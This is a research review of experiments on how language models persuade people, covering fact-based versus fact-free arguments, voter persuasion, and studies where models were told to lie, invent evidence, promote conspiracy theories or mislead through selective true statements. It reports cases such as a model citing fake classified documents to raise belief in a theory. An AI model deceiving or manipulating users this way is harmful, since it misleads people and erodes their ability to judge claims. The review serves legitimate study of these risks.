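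The no-facts instruction ruled out reasoning as well as data, so the experiment can't show whether a sound argument without statistics would have worked. The rhetoric that replaced the evidence was also mild. Asking someone to consider the families of 9/11 victims is an emotional appeal, but it is much milder than shaming or frightening them, so we can infer little from the result about those tactics. Finally, the models were arguing against conspiracy theories, a task for which true evidence is usually plentiful. Models can also talk people into such theories, and the same instruction would then take away less true evidence.

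### Voters in Canada and Poland

Political preferences are a harder case because there is no correct answer for evidence to support. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion before three national elections, with 2,306 participants in the United States, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. A model argued for one of two leading candidates over three rounds of messages. Participants then rated their preference on a 0 to 100 scale that ran from one candidate to the other.

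The main results are gaps between people who talked with models arguing for opposing sides. Each gap combines the effects of both models, so it is roughly twice the effect of one. The gap was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also assigned some people to a model they had barred from using facts, evidence or reason-based persuasion. The gap shrank by 59 percent in Canada, to 4.2 points, and by 78 percent in Poland, to 2.2 points. The shifts towards each candidate from before to after the conversation show the same pattern.

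| Candidate the model supported | Shift with facts (points) | Shift without facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney, Canada | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Pierre Poilievre, Canada | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski, Poland | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Karol Nawrocki, Poland | 5.2 | 0.4 |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. It also includes Nawrocki's own supporters, who moved 3.3 points towards his opponent after a fact-free conversation in his favour. Perhaps the vague praise made them doubt that there were better arguments for him.

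In the reports that *Nature* published under the study's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee objected that the prompt did more than take away the facts, because it also forbade the model to use rationality and critical thinking. The referee called the prompt "extremely lobotomizing" and asked to see what the model had written. The researchers replied that it had mostly replaced evidence with storytelling, and the published supplement includes samples. In one, which is coherent but weak as campaign writing, the model compares Carney to a seasoned captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener tending the economy.

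Another arm of the Polish experiment partly answers the objection. The researchers forbade the model, just as emphatically, to adapt its messages to the person it was talking to, and the gap narrowed by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. A strict prohibition therefore doesn't ruin persuasion by itself, although this one left the model with all its arguments. A more serious limit is that the no-facts prompt required the model to be positive and respectful. That ruled out appeals to anger and fear, so the experiments in these elections, too, compared evidence only with gentle rhetoric.

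The American experiment had no such arm, but one of its comparisons provides indirect evidence. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either a policy issue or a personal quality of the candidates, such as integrity. Their regression implies a gap of about 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 points for personal qualities. This may be because a model can cite more facts about a policy than about somebody's integrity, but the two subjects also differ in other ways.

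### Debunking when little is known

If evidence matters so much, a model should struggle to persuade people when there is hardly any. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The Trump case was harder because the gunman had left no manifesto and few traces online, and there was no clear official explanation to defend.

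The participants were 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first attack and 1,042 with such views about the second. Some talked with a Gemini model that tried to change their minds, and others discussed an unrelated topic with it. A third group read a list of 15 checked facts about the attack, with sources.

The debunking conversation reduced belief by 7.0 points for the Trump attack and 7.5 points for the Kirk attack compared with the unrelated chat, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with the list. The list alone therefore reduced belief by only about one point. More people dropped out of the debunking conversations than out of the other groups, and under worst-case assumptions about those dropouts, the conversation's advantage over the list holds only in the Kirk experiment.

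The model changed its approach when few facts were available. In conversations about the Trump attack, the share of sentences containing factual or logical rebuttal was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. A larger share discussed what was still unknown or the need for credible sources, or asked questions that invited the person to reflect. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations the model argued much as it did about older theories.

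Although facts were scarce, the model could still reason about evidence. It could point out that nobody had produced any sign of a plot, which Costello and colleagues count as rebuttal. The no-facts model in the earlier experiment was not allowed to make that argument, so the fall in belief here does not necessarily contradict the ablations. Costello and colleagues also suggest that the believers' views may not yet have hardened, because they too had little evidence. The researchers did not randomise the model's strategies, so it is unclear which of them helped.

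Facts probably still added to the effect. The drop of about 7 points is roughly half the 13-point difference between the baseline conversation and its control group in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, although the models and theories were different. The conversation also increased trust in the official explanation of Kirk's death by 5.1 points, but had no detectable effect on trust in the official account of the attack on Trump.

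### Relevance or volume

The concise condition seems to conflict with the finding that the number of claims predicts persuasion. Telling the model to be brief halved its words and cut its claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation, yet belief fell slightly more than in the baseline. *Just the Facts* describes this as consistent with the possibility that having the right counterevidence matters more than the amount.

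The conflict is smaller than it looks. In the political experiments of 2025, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, making 8.5 fewer claims should reduce persuasion by about 2.6 points, much less than the 6 or 7 points that the researchers could reliably detect. Their interval for the difference runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.9, which narrowly excludes a loss of 2.6. If each claim adds less than the one before, the expected loss is smaller still. And 17.7 claims is a lot, given that models Hackenburg and colleagues told to pack in information made 21.8.

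The same rough calculation works for the no-facts condition. Those models made about seven claims per conversation, few of them specific. Making 19 fewer claims than the baseline should reduce persuasion by about 5.8 points, and the actual drop was 7.2. The two research groups counted claims differently and studied different kinds of opinion, so these figures deserve little confidence. Still, they show that someone who thinks persuasion depends on the number of claims could accept most of the results in *Just the Facts*.

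The list of 15 facts is better evidence that relevance matters. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have moved people by 4.5 points, but it moved them by about one. A list cannot respond to the reader's own reasons. If someone thinks the Moon landing was staged because the flag seemed to wave, fifteen accurate statements about the rocket won't address that reason, but explaining that a horizontal rod held the flag out will. The single message in *Just the Facts* wasn't a conversation either, but the model wrote it in answer to the person's own explanation, and it kept about four fifths of the effect. This comparison is also imperfect, because the list gave information without arguing for a conclusion, and people may have skimmed it.

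In politics, tailoring arguments to the listener seems to matter less. Barring the Polish model from tailoring its arguments made no detectable difference, although the interval is wide enough to include a loss of 6 of the 9.9 points. In the 2025 experiments, giving models information about the listener added less than half a point.

The difference between the two kinds of opinion may explain this. A conspiracy belief is a specific claim about what happened, and believers can often say what convinced them. Once the model has supplied the evidence that bears directly on that reason, further facts add little. An opinion about tax, or about which of two candidates would govern better, usually rests on many considerations. No single one is decisive, but each new one can shift the opinion a little.

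If this is right, giving many facts partly substitutes for giving relevant ones, and helps mainly when the model doesn't know which reason matters to the listener. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied the number of facts and their relevance separately.

### The flooding objection

On a more critical reading, large numbers of facts persuade by wearing people down. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* (Petrova, 2025) describes the systems as "overwhelming users" with information. If people give in because they can't keep up, even accurate evidence can be manipulative.

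The conspiracy experiments give this reading little support. If the volume of information had pressured people into agreeing, halving the length of the replies should have weakened the effect, but belief fell at least as far. People who had changed their minds mostly said that facts and logic fitted to their own claims had convinced them. Those who hadn't often complained that the model offered too little depth or evidence, which they would be unlikely to say if it had overwhelmed them. People are not always good judges of what persuaded them, but data from the 2024 study fit their accounts. In that study, the effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to revise one's beliefs in response to evidence. The researchers measured this trait about twelve days after the conversation, so being persuaded might have led some people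 to describe themselves as more open-minded.

The objection is harder to dismiss for political opinions. When Hackenburg and colleagues made models write shorter and slower replies, the replies were less persuasive. That would happen if the longer, faster replies had overwhelmed people, but also if people learned less from the shorter, slower ones. A person can also understand every claim and still be misled. Rand, who co-authored both the 2025 experiments and the voter study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". But AIhub quotes him warning that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

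People are less likely to look for omissions if they think the source is neutral. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants in the voter experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. But in the American experiment, the instructions described the AI as neutral and non-judgemental, and the researchers disclosed its aim only afterwards.

Deliberative polls show how opinions change when people have time and balanced information, a standard that helps distinguish informing people from overwhelming them. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them vetted briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the changes in four such polls with the changes that conversations with language models produce.

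Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 people in the United States and had three quarters of them discuss a policy topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest talked with a model about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from the earlier polls, on subjects such as voting rules, energy, taxes and chatbots. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after talking to a model with the average change in the poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the conversations too. This association was statistically significant for both the political questions and those about chatbots, but it did not appear among people who had talked about travel.

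This is mildly reassuring. If the models had merely confused people, there would be little reason for opinions to move in the same direction as after days of organised discussion. But Hewitt and colleagues asked people to treat the model as a discussion partner and did not tell it to win them over, so the result describes ordinary conversations about politics. A model that argues for one side with every fact it can find might do much worse on the same test. The researchers also warn that similar changes in opinion may come about in different ways.

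One clear difference was that the average distance between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the deliberative polls, but did not shrink after conversations with models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more often than human opponents do, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that people in the polls met fellow citizens who disagreed with them, while each participant in the experiment talked to a model alone.

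## Whether lying helps when the position stays the same

A model loses most of its persuasive power without facts, but that doesn't show that the facts have to be true. The direct test is to have a model argue for the same position with and without permission to lie. In the few experiments that have done this, invented evidence helped in short written arguments, but permission to invent it did not help in conversation.

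### Written arguments

The best-known early test comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues had Claude models write short arguments about social and policy issues. Most of the prompts asked for a particular style, such as strict logical reasoning, but one let the model make up facts and sources. People rated their agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale before and after reading an argument for it. The arguments written under the prompt that allowed fabrication changed their ratings most.

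In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) reused the deceptive arguments and describe what the models wrote when they were allowed to fabricate. Five models, from Claude 1.3 to Claude 3 Opus, had each written three arguments of about 250 words for each of 56 claims, for a total of 840. One argument for giving teenagers unrestricted access to AI companions cited safety protocols that did not exist. Another cited research to claim that lab-grown meat would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 82 to 87 percent, but left out that nobody can yet achieve such a reduction. The second example is closer to paltering than to lying, so a prompt that permits fabrication can also produce other kinds of deception.

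The 2024 result is now mostly of historical interest. Much more capable models have replaced the ones tested. The prompts also differed in style as well as honesty, so the deceptive arguments may have done better partly because the other prompts restricted how the model could write.

Yeo and colleagues compared deceptive and honest arguments more directly. Their control group read arguments for the same positions, but these used only real statistics, research and cases. They randomly assigned 602 people to ten groups of about 60. Everyone read ten arguments by Claude Sonnet 4 on different topics, such as self-driving cars, lab-grown meat or the risks of colonising Mars. Five supported the reader's existing view and five opposed it. Eight groups read arguments that each used a single deceptive strategy, and one group read arguments that combined three of these strategies.

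Two strategies clearly changed opinions more than the factual arguments did, but only when the argument opposed the reader's view. The more successful was information manipulation, inventing data or presenting real data selectively. It moved readers in the intended direction in 69.7 percent of the cases where they initially disagreed. The other was uncertainty exploitation, keeping a claim vague and challenging the reader to disprove it, which succeeded in 57.3 percent of such cases.

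Inventing an expert's support was much less effective. Arguments with made-up credentials, or with quotations that were false or out of context, moved 39.7 percent of opposed readers and were not clearly more persuasive than the factual arguments. Readers learn from an invented endorsement that somebody important agrees, but they get little reason to agree themselves. The social norms prompt in the 2025 political experiments may have done poorly for the same reason.

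Yeo and colleagues' experiment shows that invented or selected data can persuade better than honest evidence for the same position, but its topics favoured invention in two ways. The researchers chose the ten topics on which the most people had been neutral, and they preferred emerging technologies and rules on which society has not reached a consensus. Few solid figures exist on the risks of a Mars colony, for example, so a writer who is willing to invent them has an advantage. The researchers also tested each strategy with only 20 texts, all by one model, so a few unusually good or bad arguments could have affected a strategy's result.

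Short messages also differ from conversations. In the 2025 political experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. A 250-word argument has room for only a handful of claims, so replacing a dull true one with a striking false one could change its effect considerably. In a conversation, the model can make many more claims and can often find another true one. The listener can also ask where a number came from, unlike the reader of a fixed text.

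### Permission to lie in conversation

In the second of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of allowing a model to lie. They used one model, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B. Some people talked to a version with the information prompt, the most persuasive of the eight strategies. Another 1,840 talked to a version with a deceptive prompt, which described the model as an "unscrupulous canvasser" and told it to make up evidence whenever this might persuade better than the truth.

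The deceptive version was 0.73 points less persuasive on British political issues, with a 95 percent interval from −1.74 to 0.28 (p = .157). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the interval suggests that any benefit from telling this model to lie would be too small to matter.

It is much less clear what the result shows about lying itself, because the deceptive model told few extra lies. The fact-checking model rated about 73 percent of the deceptive model's claims as accurate, only 2.5 percentage points lower than under the information prompt. That prompt did not tell the model to lie, but it did not require accuracy either, and about a quarter of the claims made under it were inaccurate.

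This result can rule out little, as a rough calculation shows. In a conversation with 20 claims, a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the share of false claims means that half a claim, on average, is false instead of true. Suppose a true claim moves opinion by 0.3 points and a false one by 0.8. False claims would then be more than twice as persuasive as true ones, yet the deceptive model would gain only 0.25 points, which is inside the interval.

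Refusals probably don't explain why the model held back from lying. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their Llama models for conversation on data from which they had removed refusals. The prompt told the model to fabricate only where this would be more persuasive, and a true claim may often have worked just as well. The model may also have told lies that the fact-checking missed. Nobody can look up an invented conversation with a neighbour, and an invented statistic that happens to be close to the real one may still score above 50.

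The comparison also seems to have put the deceptive model at a small disadvantage. Its prompt, as published, leaves out most of the practical advice in the information prompt, such as using analogies and answering common misconceptions. The reported sample sizes also suggest that about 400 people in the comparison group, nearly a quarter, talked to a model that also used a reward model to choose its replies. Reward models made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average, so this could account for about half a point of the 0.73-point difference. Adjusting for it would bring the estimate closer to zero, but the data would then be compatible with a gain of up to about 0.8 points from permission to lie.

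A better test would compare a model that lies often with one that tells only the truth. Researchers presented an experiment with roughly this design at a conference in 2026. Participants talked to either an honest or a dishonest model about one of four policy issues, but the public abstract doesn't give the result.

### Replacing true claims with false ones

The rest of the 2025 data provides a second, less direct test. Conditions that produced more claims were more persuasive, but they often produced more false claims too. False claims could therefore look persuasive only because they appear alongside many other claims. To separate the two effects, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how the average change in opinion in each randomised condition varied with the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones.

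If the total number of claims stays the same, each additional inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one. The fourth column of the table can therefore be read as the change in persuasion associated with that replacement.

| Conversations | Models | One more accurate claim (points) | A false claim in place of a true one (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first conversation | 13, from very small models to GPT-4o | +1.21 | −3.45 | −4.05 to −2.86 |
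| Experiment 1, second conversation | GPT-4o only | +0.43 | −0.20 | −4.07 to 3.66 |
| Experiment 2 | Two Llama models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | +0.49 | −0.35 | −0.89 to 0.18 |
| Experiment 3 | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | +0.31 | −0.30 | −0.51 to −0.08 |

The researchers report no evidence of a positive link between false claims and persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. All four estimates of this link are negative, two of them clearly so. In the third experiment, each additional true claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional false claim with only 0.01 points more (0.31 − 0.30).

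These results don't show that people see through false claims and ignore them, because the researchers randomised models and prompts but not the accuracy of individual claims. Models that get facts wrong tend to have other weaknesses. In the first experiment, only 40 percent of the smallest model's claims were rated accurate, compared with 85 percent for GPT-4o, and the smallest model presumably also wrote worse arguments and answered objections less well. This probably explains much of the implausibly large −3.45. The same problem affects the third experiment, where Grok-3 made the least accurate claims and was less persuasive than GPT-4.5, possibly for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The second conversation of the first experiment avoids this problem because everyone talked to the same model, but its interval is too wide to be useful.

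The analysis is therefore good evidence that falsehoods did not cause the persuasion in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues think the falsehoods were more likely a by-product. However, the analysis is weak evidence that replacing a true claim with a false one makes a model less persuasive.

### Whether people notice

Lying may backfire if people notice it, because they then have good reason to distrust everything else the persuader tells them. In the 2026 comparison of models with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up" and compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that fact-checking had found inaccurate. The correlation was only 0.05, which means the share of false claims accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in people's suspicions.

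Participants also seem to have found false claims informative. Their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Errors in the automated fact-checking would weaken the correlation, so people may detect falsehoods slightly better than 0.05 suggests. The question was also about lying, so someone who thought a claim was wrong may have put it down to an honest mistake. Even so, participants clearly had little success telling true claims from false ones. This is not surprising, since few people know the figures on facial recognition or high-speed rail well enough to spot a wrong one while chatting.

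If people can't tell true claims from false ones, both should persuade about equally well, which fits their similar associations with persuasion in the 2026 data. It would also explain why the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims (R² of 0.75 against 0.89). If false claims had no effect, leaving them out should not have made the prediction worse. However, there were so few groups of conversations that one or two unusual ones could have caused the drop.

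These findings conflict with the negative estimates from 2025. Newer models may tell more plausible falsehoods, or the 2025 estimates may mostly reflect that inaccurate models are generally weaker. Nobody has randomly assigned true and false claims within otherwise identical conversations, so the conflict is unresolved. Neither set of data suggests that false claims persuade better than true ones.

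Noticing a false claim doesn't always protect people. Yeo and colleagues asked ten people to think aloud as they read arguments that used the two most effective strategies. One thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" to be true but said that, apart from the numbers, "I thought it could be possible". Another, who at first strongly opposed a ban on selling petrol cars, read an invented claim that electric vehicles would cut toxic emissions by over 90 percent. This person doubted the figure but found the general argument plausible, and moved to the neutral midpoint of the scale.

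These readers treated the numbers as inessential to the causal argument and judged the argument separately. That may be reasonable, since replacing petrol cars does reduce exhaust fumes whether or not the 90 percent figure is right. But an honest version could have made the same argument with a real figure, so the invented one may have added little for readers like these. Ten people are too few to show how common this reaction is, and it can't be the whole explanation, because manipulated data outperformed real data in the main experiment.

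Knowing the topic seems to offer some protection. In the main experiment, people who said they were more familiar with a topic changed their views less when an argument opposed them, especially when it used information manipulation or uncertainty exploitation. They may have noticed something wrong with the arguments, or they may have held firmer opinions.

All of these experiments measured opinion immediately, before people had much opportunity to look anything up. Lying had little immediate downside, but journalists, opponents and voters' own friends could expose a campaign that lies to thousands of voters, and the experiments cannot show what happens after that.

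### When a lie would add something

The results fit together if lies are useful mainly when true claims run out. Suppose that a conversation has room for *n* claims, that the model can find *m* true and relevant ones, and that each claim moves opinion by *w* points whether or not it is true. An honest model makes *n* claims if it can find that many, and otherwise stops at *m*. A model that may lie can always fill the conversation, so permission to lie is worth

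gain from lying = *w* × (*n* − *m*) if *m* is smaller than *n*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model is arguing for more spending on railways in a conversation with room for 20 claims, each worth 0.3 points. If it knows 50 relevant facts, it gains nothing by lying, because every lie takes the place of a truth that would have worked equally well. If it can find only five, it can add 15 invented claims and gain 4.5 points. The real gain would be smaller, since each additional claim probably adds less than the one before.

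This would explain why permission to lie did not help a model arguing about familiar British policies, but invented data helped in arguments about new technologies. It is a conjecture, because no experiment has varied the amount of true evidence available while keeping everything else the same. The two experiments also differed in format, in the models they used and in how much the models lied.

The calculation assumes that a lie is no more persuasive than a true claim. This may be wrong, because a persuader who invents evidence can exaggerate the size of an effect. If a policy would cut hospital waiting times by 3 percent, a dishonest model can claim 30 percent, and most listeners would not know the difference. A claim of 95 percent would probably make them suspicious. The most useful lie is therefore considerably more impressive than the truth but still believable, and such a lie is hard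 to find when the honest evidence is already strong.

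## Arguing for a falsehood: lies, selective truth and the effect of requiring accuracy

A model can find plenty of true facts to support more railway spending, but very few to support the claim that NASA staged the Moon landing. If lying helps mainly when true evidence runs out, permission to lie should help a model much more with the Moon landing argument. Researchers have tested models on false claims using conspiracy theories, where the evidence is often messy, and quiz questions, which have an answer key.

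### Promoting and debunking the same theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, ran four experiments with 3,996 adults in the United States. Each participant described a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about and gave reasons for and against it. The researchers kept only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 0 to 100 scale, and randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either for or against the theory. Starting with undecided people makes the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways.

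The first three experiments used GPT-4o.

| Experiment | Model | Could it invent evidence? | Rise in belief when promoting (points) | Fall in belief when debunking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | Yes | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | Yes | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o | No, accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The figures for experiment 2 come from the paper's January 2026 version. The others come from the July revision, which recalculated some results and added the fourth experiment.

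When the model could invent evidence, it promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference: standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards. One participant in the first experiment gave a rating of 49 to the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After the model cited supposedly classified documents and independent laboratory findings of barium and aluminium in the air, the rating rose to 99.

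None of the experiments had a control group. The 25.7-point difference between the promotion and debunking groups in the first experiment is still a sound estimate, because participants were randomly assigned. How much of that difference came from promotion and how much from debunking depends on how belief would have changed without any persuasion. If it would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as it did among people who chatted about unrelated subjects in *Just the Facts*, the effect of promotion was 15.0 points and that of debunking was 10.7. The two effects are therefore similar, but the data can't show that they are equal.

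The two groups also differed in how far individuals moved, which the averages don't show. According to the January version, debunking shifted 16 percent of people in the first experiment by at least 40 points, while promotion shifted only 8 percent that far. Small and moderate shifts were more common after promotion. Promotion seems to have convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led fewer people to give theirs up almost entirely. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes. But part of the difference may come from the scale, because people in the debunking group started at about 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40.

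People preferred the model that misled them by promoting a theory to the one that debunked it. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale) and said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 on a ten-point scale). They also found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 after debunking. They considered the two models about equally unbiased. One likely reason for the preference is that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the promoting model agreed with a suspicion they already had. Claims about secret programmes and suppressed documents are also almost certain to be new to most people, especially if the model invented them.

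### Requiring accuracy

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. They fact-checked the claims that supported its assigned position, which scored an average of 85.6 out of 100 for accuracy when the model promoted a theory and 89.9 when it debunked one. Debunking worked about as well as before, but promoting a theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment.

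The truth-constrained condition was a separate experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to a model that could lie or one that could not. Its participants were 48 years old on average, about eleven years younger than those in the other two experiments, and the researchers label its results exploratory. But if this group had been harder to persuade, debunking should have become less effective too. Within the truth-constrained experiment, participants were randomly assigned to promotion or debunking. For promotion and debunking to have been equally persuasive, belief would have had to fall by about 3.2 points without any persuasion, more than twice the drop in the control group of *Just the Facts*.

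Requiring accuracy weakened promotion in two ways. First, the model sometimes did not follow its instructions to promote the theory. In the January version's analysis, it tried to persuade people of the theory in only 85 percent of the conversations where it was instructed to, compared with 99 percent for debunking. The researchers read 60 of the failures and found that the model often began by advocating the theory, then started to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average, as much as deliberate debunking did.

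The model was also less persuasive when it did comply. A rough calculation separates the two causes. In the January version, the average rise over all promoting conversations was 4.8 points. If about 15 percent of them lowered belief by 14.4 points, the rest must have raised it by about 8. Of the 7 points that promotion lost relative to the second experiment, weaker arguments therefore account for roughly 4, and refusals and reversals for roughly 3. (The January version describes the effect in complying conversations as 67 percent smaller than in the second experiment. But 8 is about two thirds of 11.9, so 67 percent is probably the share that remained.)

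Leaving out the failures could make honest promotion look better than it was, because the model may have given up mainly on the weakest theories. The researchers therefore estimated which debunking conversations were ones where the model would have argued for the theory instead if asked. Among these matched conversations, honest promotion was still 3.2 points less effective than debunking (95 percent interval 0.2 to 6.1).

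### Misleading people with true statements

Belief still rose when the model had to be accurate, and Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a model talking to someone who is unsure whether drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer could truthfully say that tobacco companies buried evidence that smoking kills, and that the US Public Health Service lied to black men with syphilis for more than 40 years. These facts make a cover-up feel plausible, but they aren't evidence that a cure exists. The model would also leave out that cancer is many different diseases, and that thousands of competing laboratories would gain a lot from announcing a cure.

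The most accurate conversations support this explanation. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the first, second and third experiments. A model evidently didn't need many false claims to be persuasive. But the researchers inferred paltering from the remaining effect and did not count instances. The models also still made some inaccurate claims under the constraint, and not every theory was clearly false. One topic was whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and an undecided person who hears accurate evidence for that may be right to find it more likely. Some of the remaining effect may therefore be ordinary persuasion.

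*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) shows more directly what models do with facts when they have a goal. In each of 160 scenarios, a model received three facts for and three against a decision, for example about a financial product. It wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution that wanted, say, more people to sign up. The instructions never asked it to deceive anyone. The researchers compared the two summaries for 12 configurations of models such as GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v4 and Llama 3.1.

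The models rarely left out unfavourable facts and mostly changed the order and wording instead. The goal raised the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first by 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Wording shifted in favour of the goal by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, a model might describe a maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900", which is accurate but makes the number sound small. Giannouris and colleagues measured only the text, so their results don't show how much these changes affect readers, but they suggest that checking a summary for false statements and missing facts would overlook most of the slant.

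*Machine Bullshit* (2025) links paltering to worse decisions. It estimates how strongly four misleading habits in an AI assistant, including paltering, empty rhetoric and unverified claims, were associated with users' poorer choices in a marketplace task after they talked with it. Before the assistant was trained on human feedback, which teaches a model to give replies that people rate highly, paltering and unverified claims were about equally harmful. After that training, the estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, from −0.49 to −0.89 on the study's measure of benefit to the user, making it the most harmful of the four. These are associations within conversations, so other problems that occurred alongside paltering could have contributed.

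### Steering people to wrong answers

Quiz questions remove the doubt about what is true. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people answer ten two-option questions. Some were trivia questions, some paired a real answer with an invented one, and some asked for forecasts. A fifth of the participants worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they had argued for. The model's instructions allowed it to lie.

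| Persuader | Direction | Answers that followed the persuader (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Right answer | 88.6 | 82.4 |
| Paid humans | Right answer | 85.1 | 78.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wrong answer | 45.7 | 55.1 |
| Paid humans | Wrong answer | 35.4 | 62.4 |

The third column overstates the advantage of truth, because most people would have chosen the right answer without any help. The last column, in which Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points but raised it by only 12.2, is biased towards falsehood, because only about 30 percent of answers could improve, while 70 percent could get worse. Claude corrected a net 41 percent of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled a net 22 percent of those that would have been right. By that measure truth did about twice as well, although people who get an answer right often know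 it, and people who get it wrong are often guessing. The experiment shows clearly that a model can mislead people who have money at stake, but it is weaker evidence about whether truth or falsehood is more persuasive.

Claude's lead over the paid humans was larger for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5 points). In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 also did better than those humans only when it argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues point out that there was little room to do better on right answers. It may also be that a persuader arguing for a false answer has to come up with the evidence, which is hard for a person typing quickly. One question asked whether *The Scream* or the non-existent *The Ballet of the Swan* made Edvard Munch famous. Arguing for the right answer, Claude described the distorted face, the orange sky and an auction price of about 120 million, while a human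 persuader said only that he knew Munch well. To argue for the wrong answer, a persuader would have to make up a painting, which a language model can do in seconds.

Confident wording may also have contributed. Claude used words expressing complete certainty, such as "definitely", more often than the humans did, and an exploratory analysis linked this to about 1.5 points of its overall lead of nearly 8. The 2026 study of models competing against champion debaters did not find that a confident tone contributed.

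Misleading people reduced Claude's influence on them even within ten questions. People followed its wrong advice less as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their response to its right advice did not clearly change. After staying at least 80 percent confident in the correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, people followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no detectable difference.

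### How much protection knowledge gives

Those results are hard to interpret because the starting accuracy was 70 percent. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem by using science, logic and probability questions that people got right about half the time. GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 then argued for one of the two answers and was allowed to say false things.

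The researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and the participant could not tell from its earlier record whether it was right. The model persuaded participants 81 percent of the time when it argued for the true answer and 71 percent when it argued for the false one. The gap was about 1 percentage point for participants who were 50 percent confident in their first answer and about 17 points for those who were 90 percent confident. Nearly all of this difference came from people who were confidently right and resisted being misled. When people don't know much about a question, a model that may lie is about as persuasive arguing for the false answer as for the true one.

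This also helps to explain why wrong advice became less persuasive in the study by Liu and colleagues, whose participants knew many of the answers and could tell when the model was wrong. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust a misleading model only when they were told the correct answers. Two of these experiments ended with a question on which participants had very little confidence. Without feedback, a model that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row still persuaded 89 percent of people on that question, compared with 90 percent for a model that had been right four times. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 61 and 95 percent. They ran these two experiments at different times, but a third, which assigned feedback at random, showed the same pattern.

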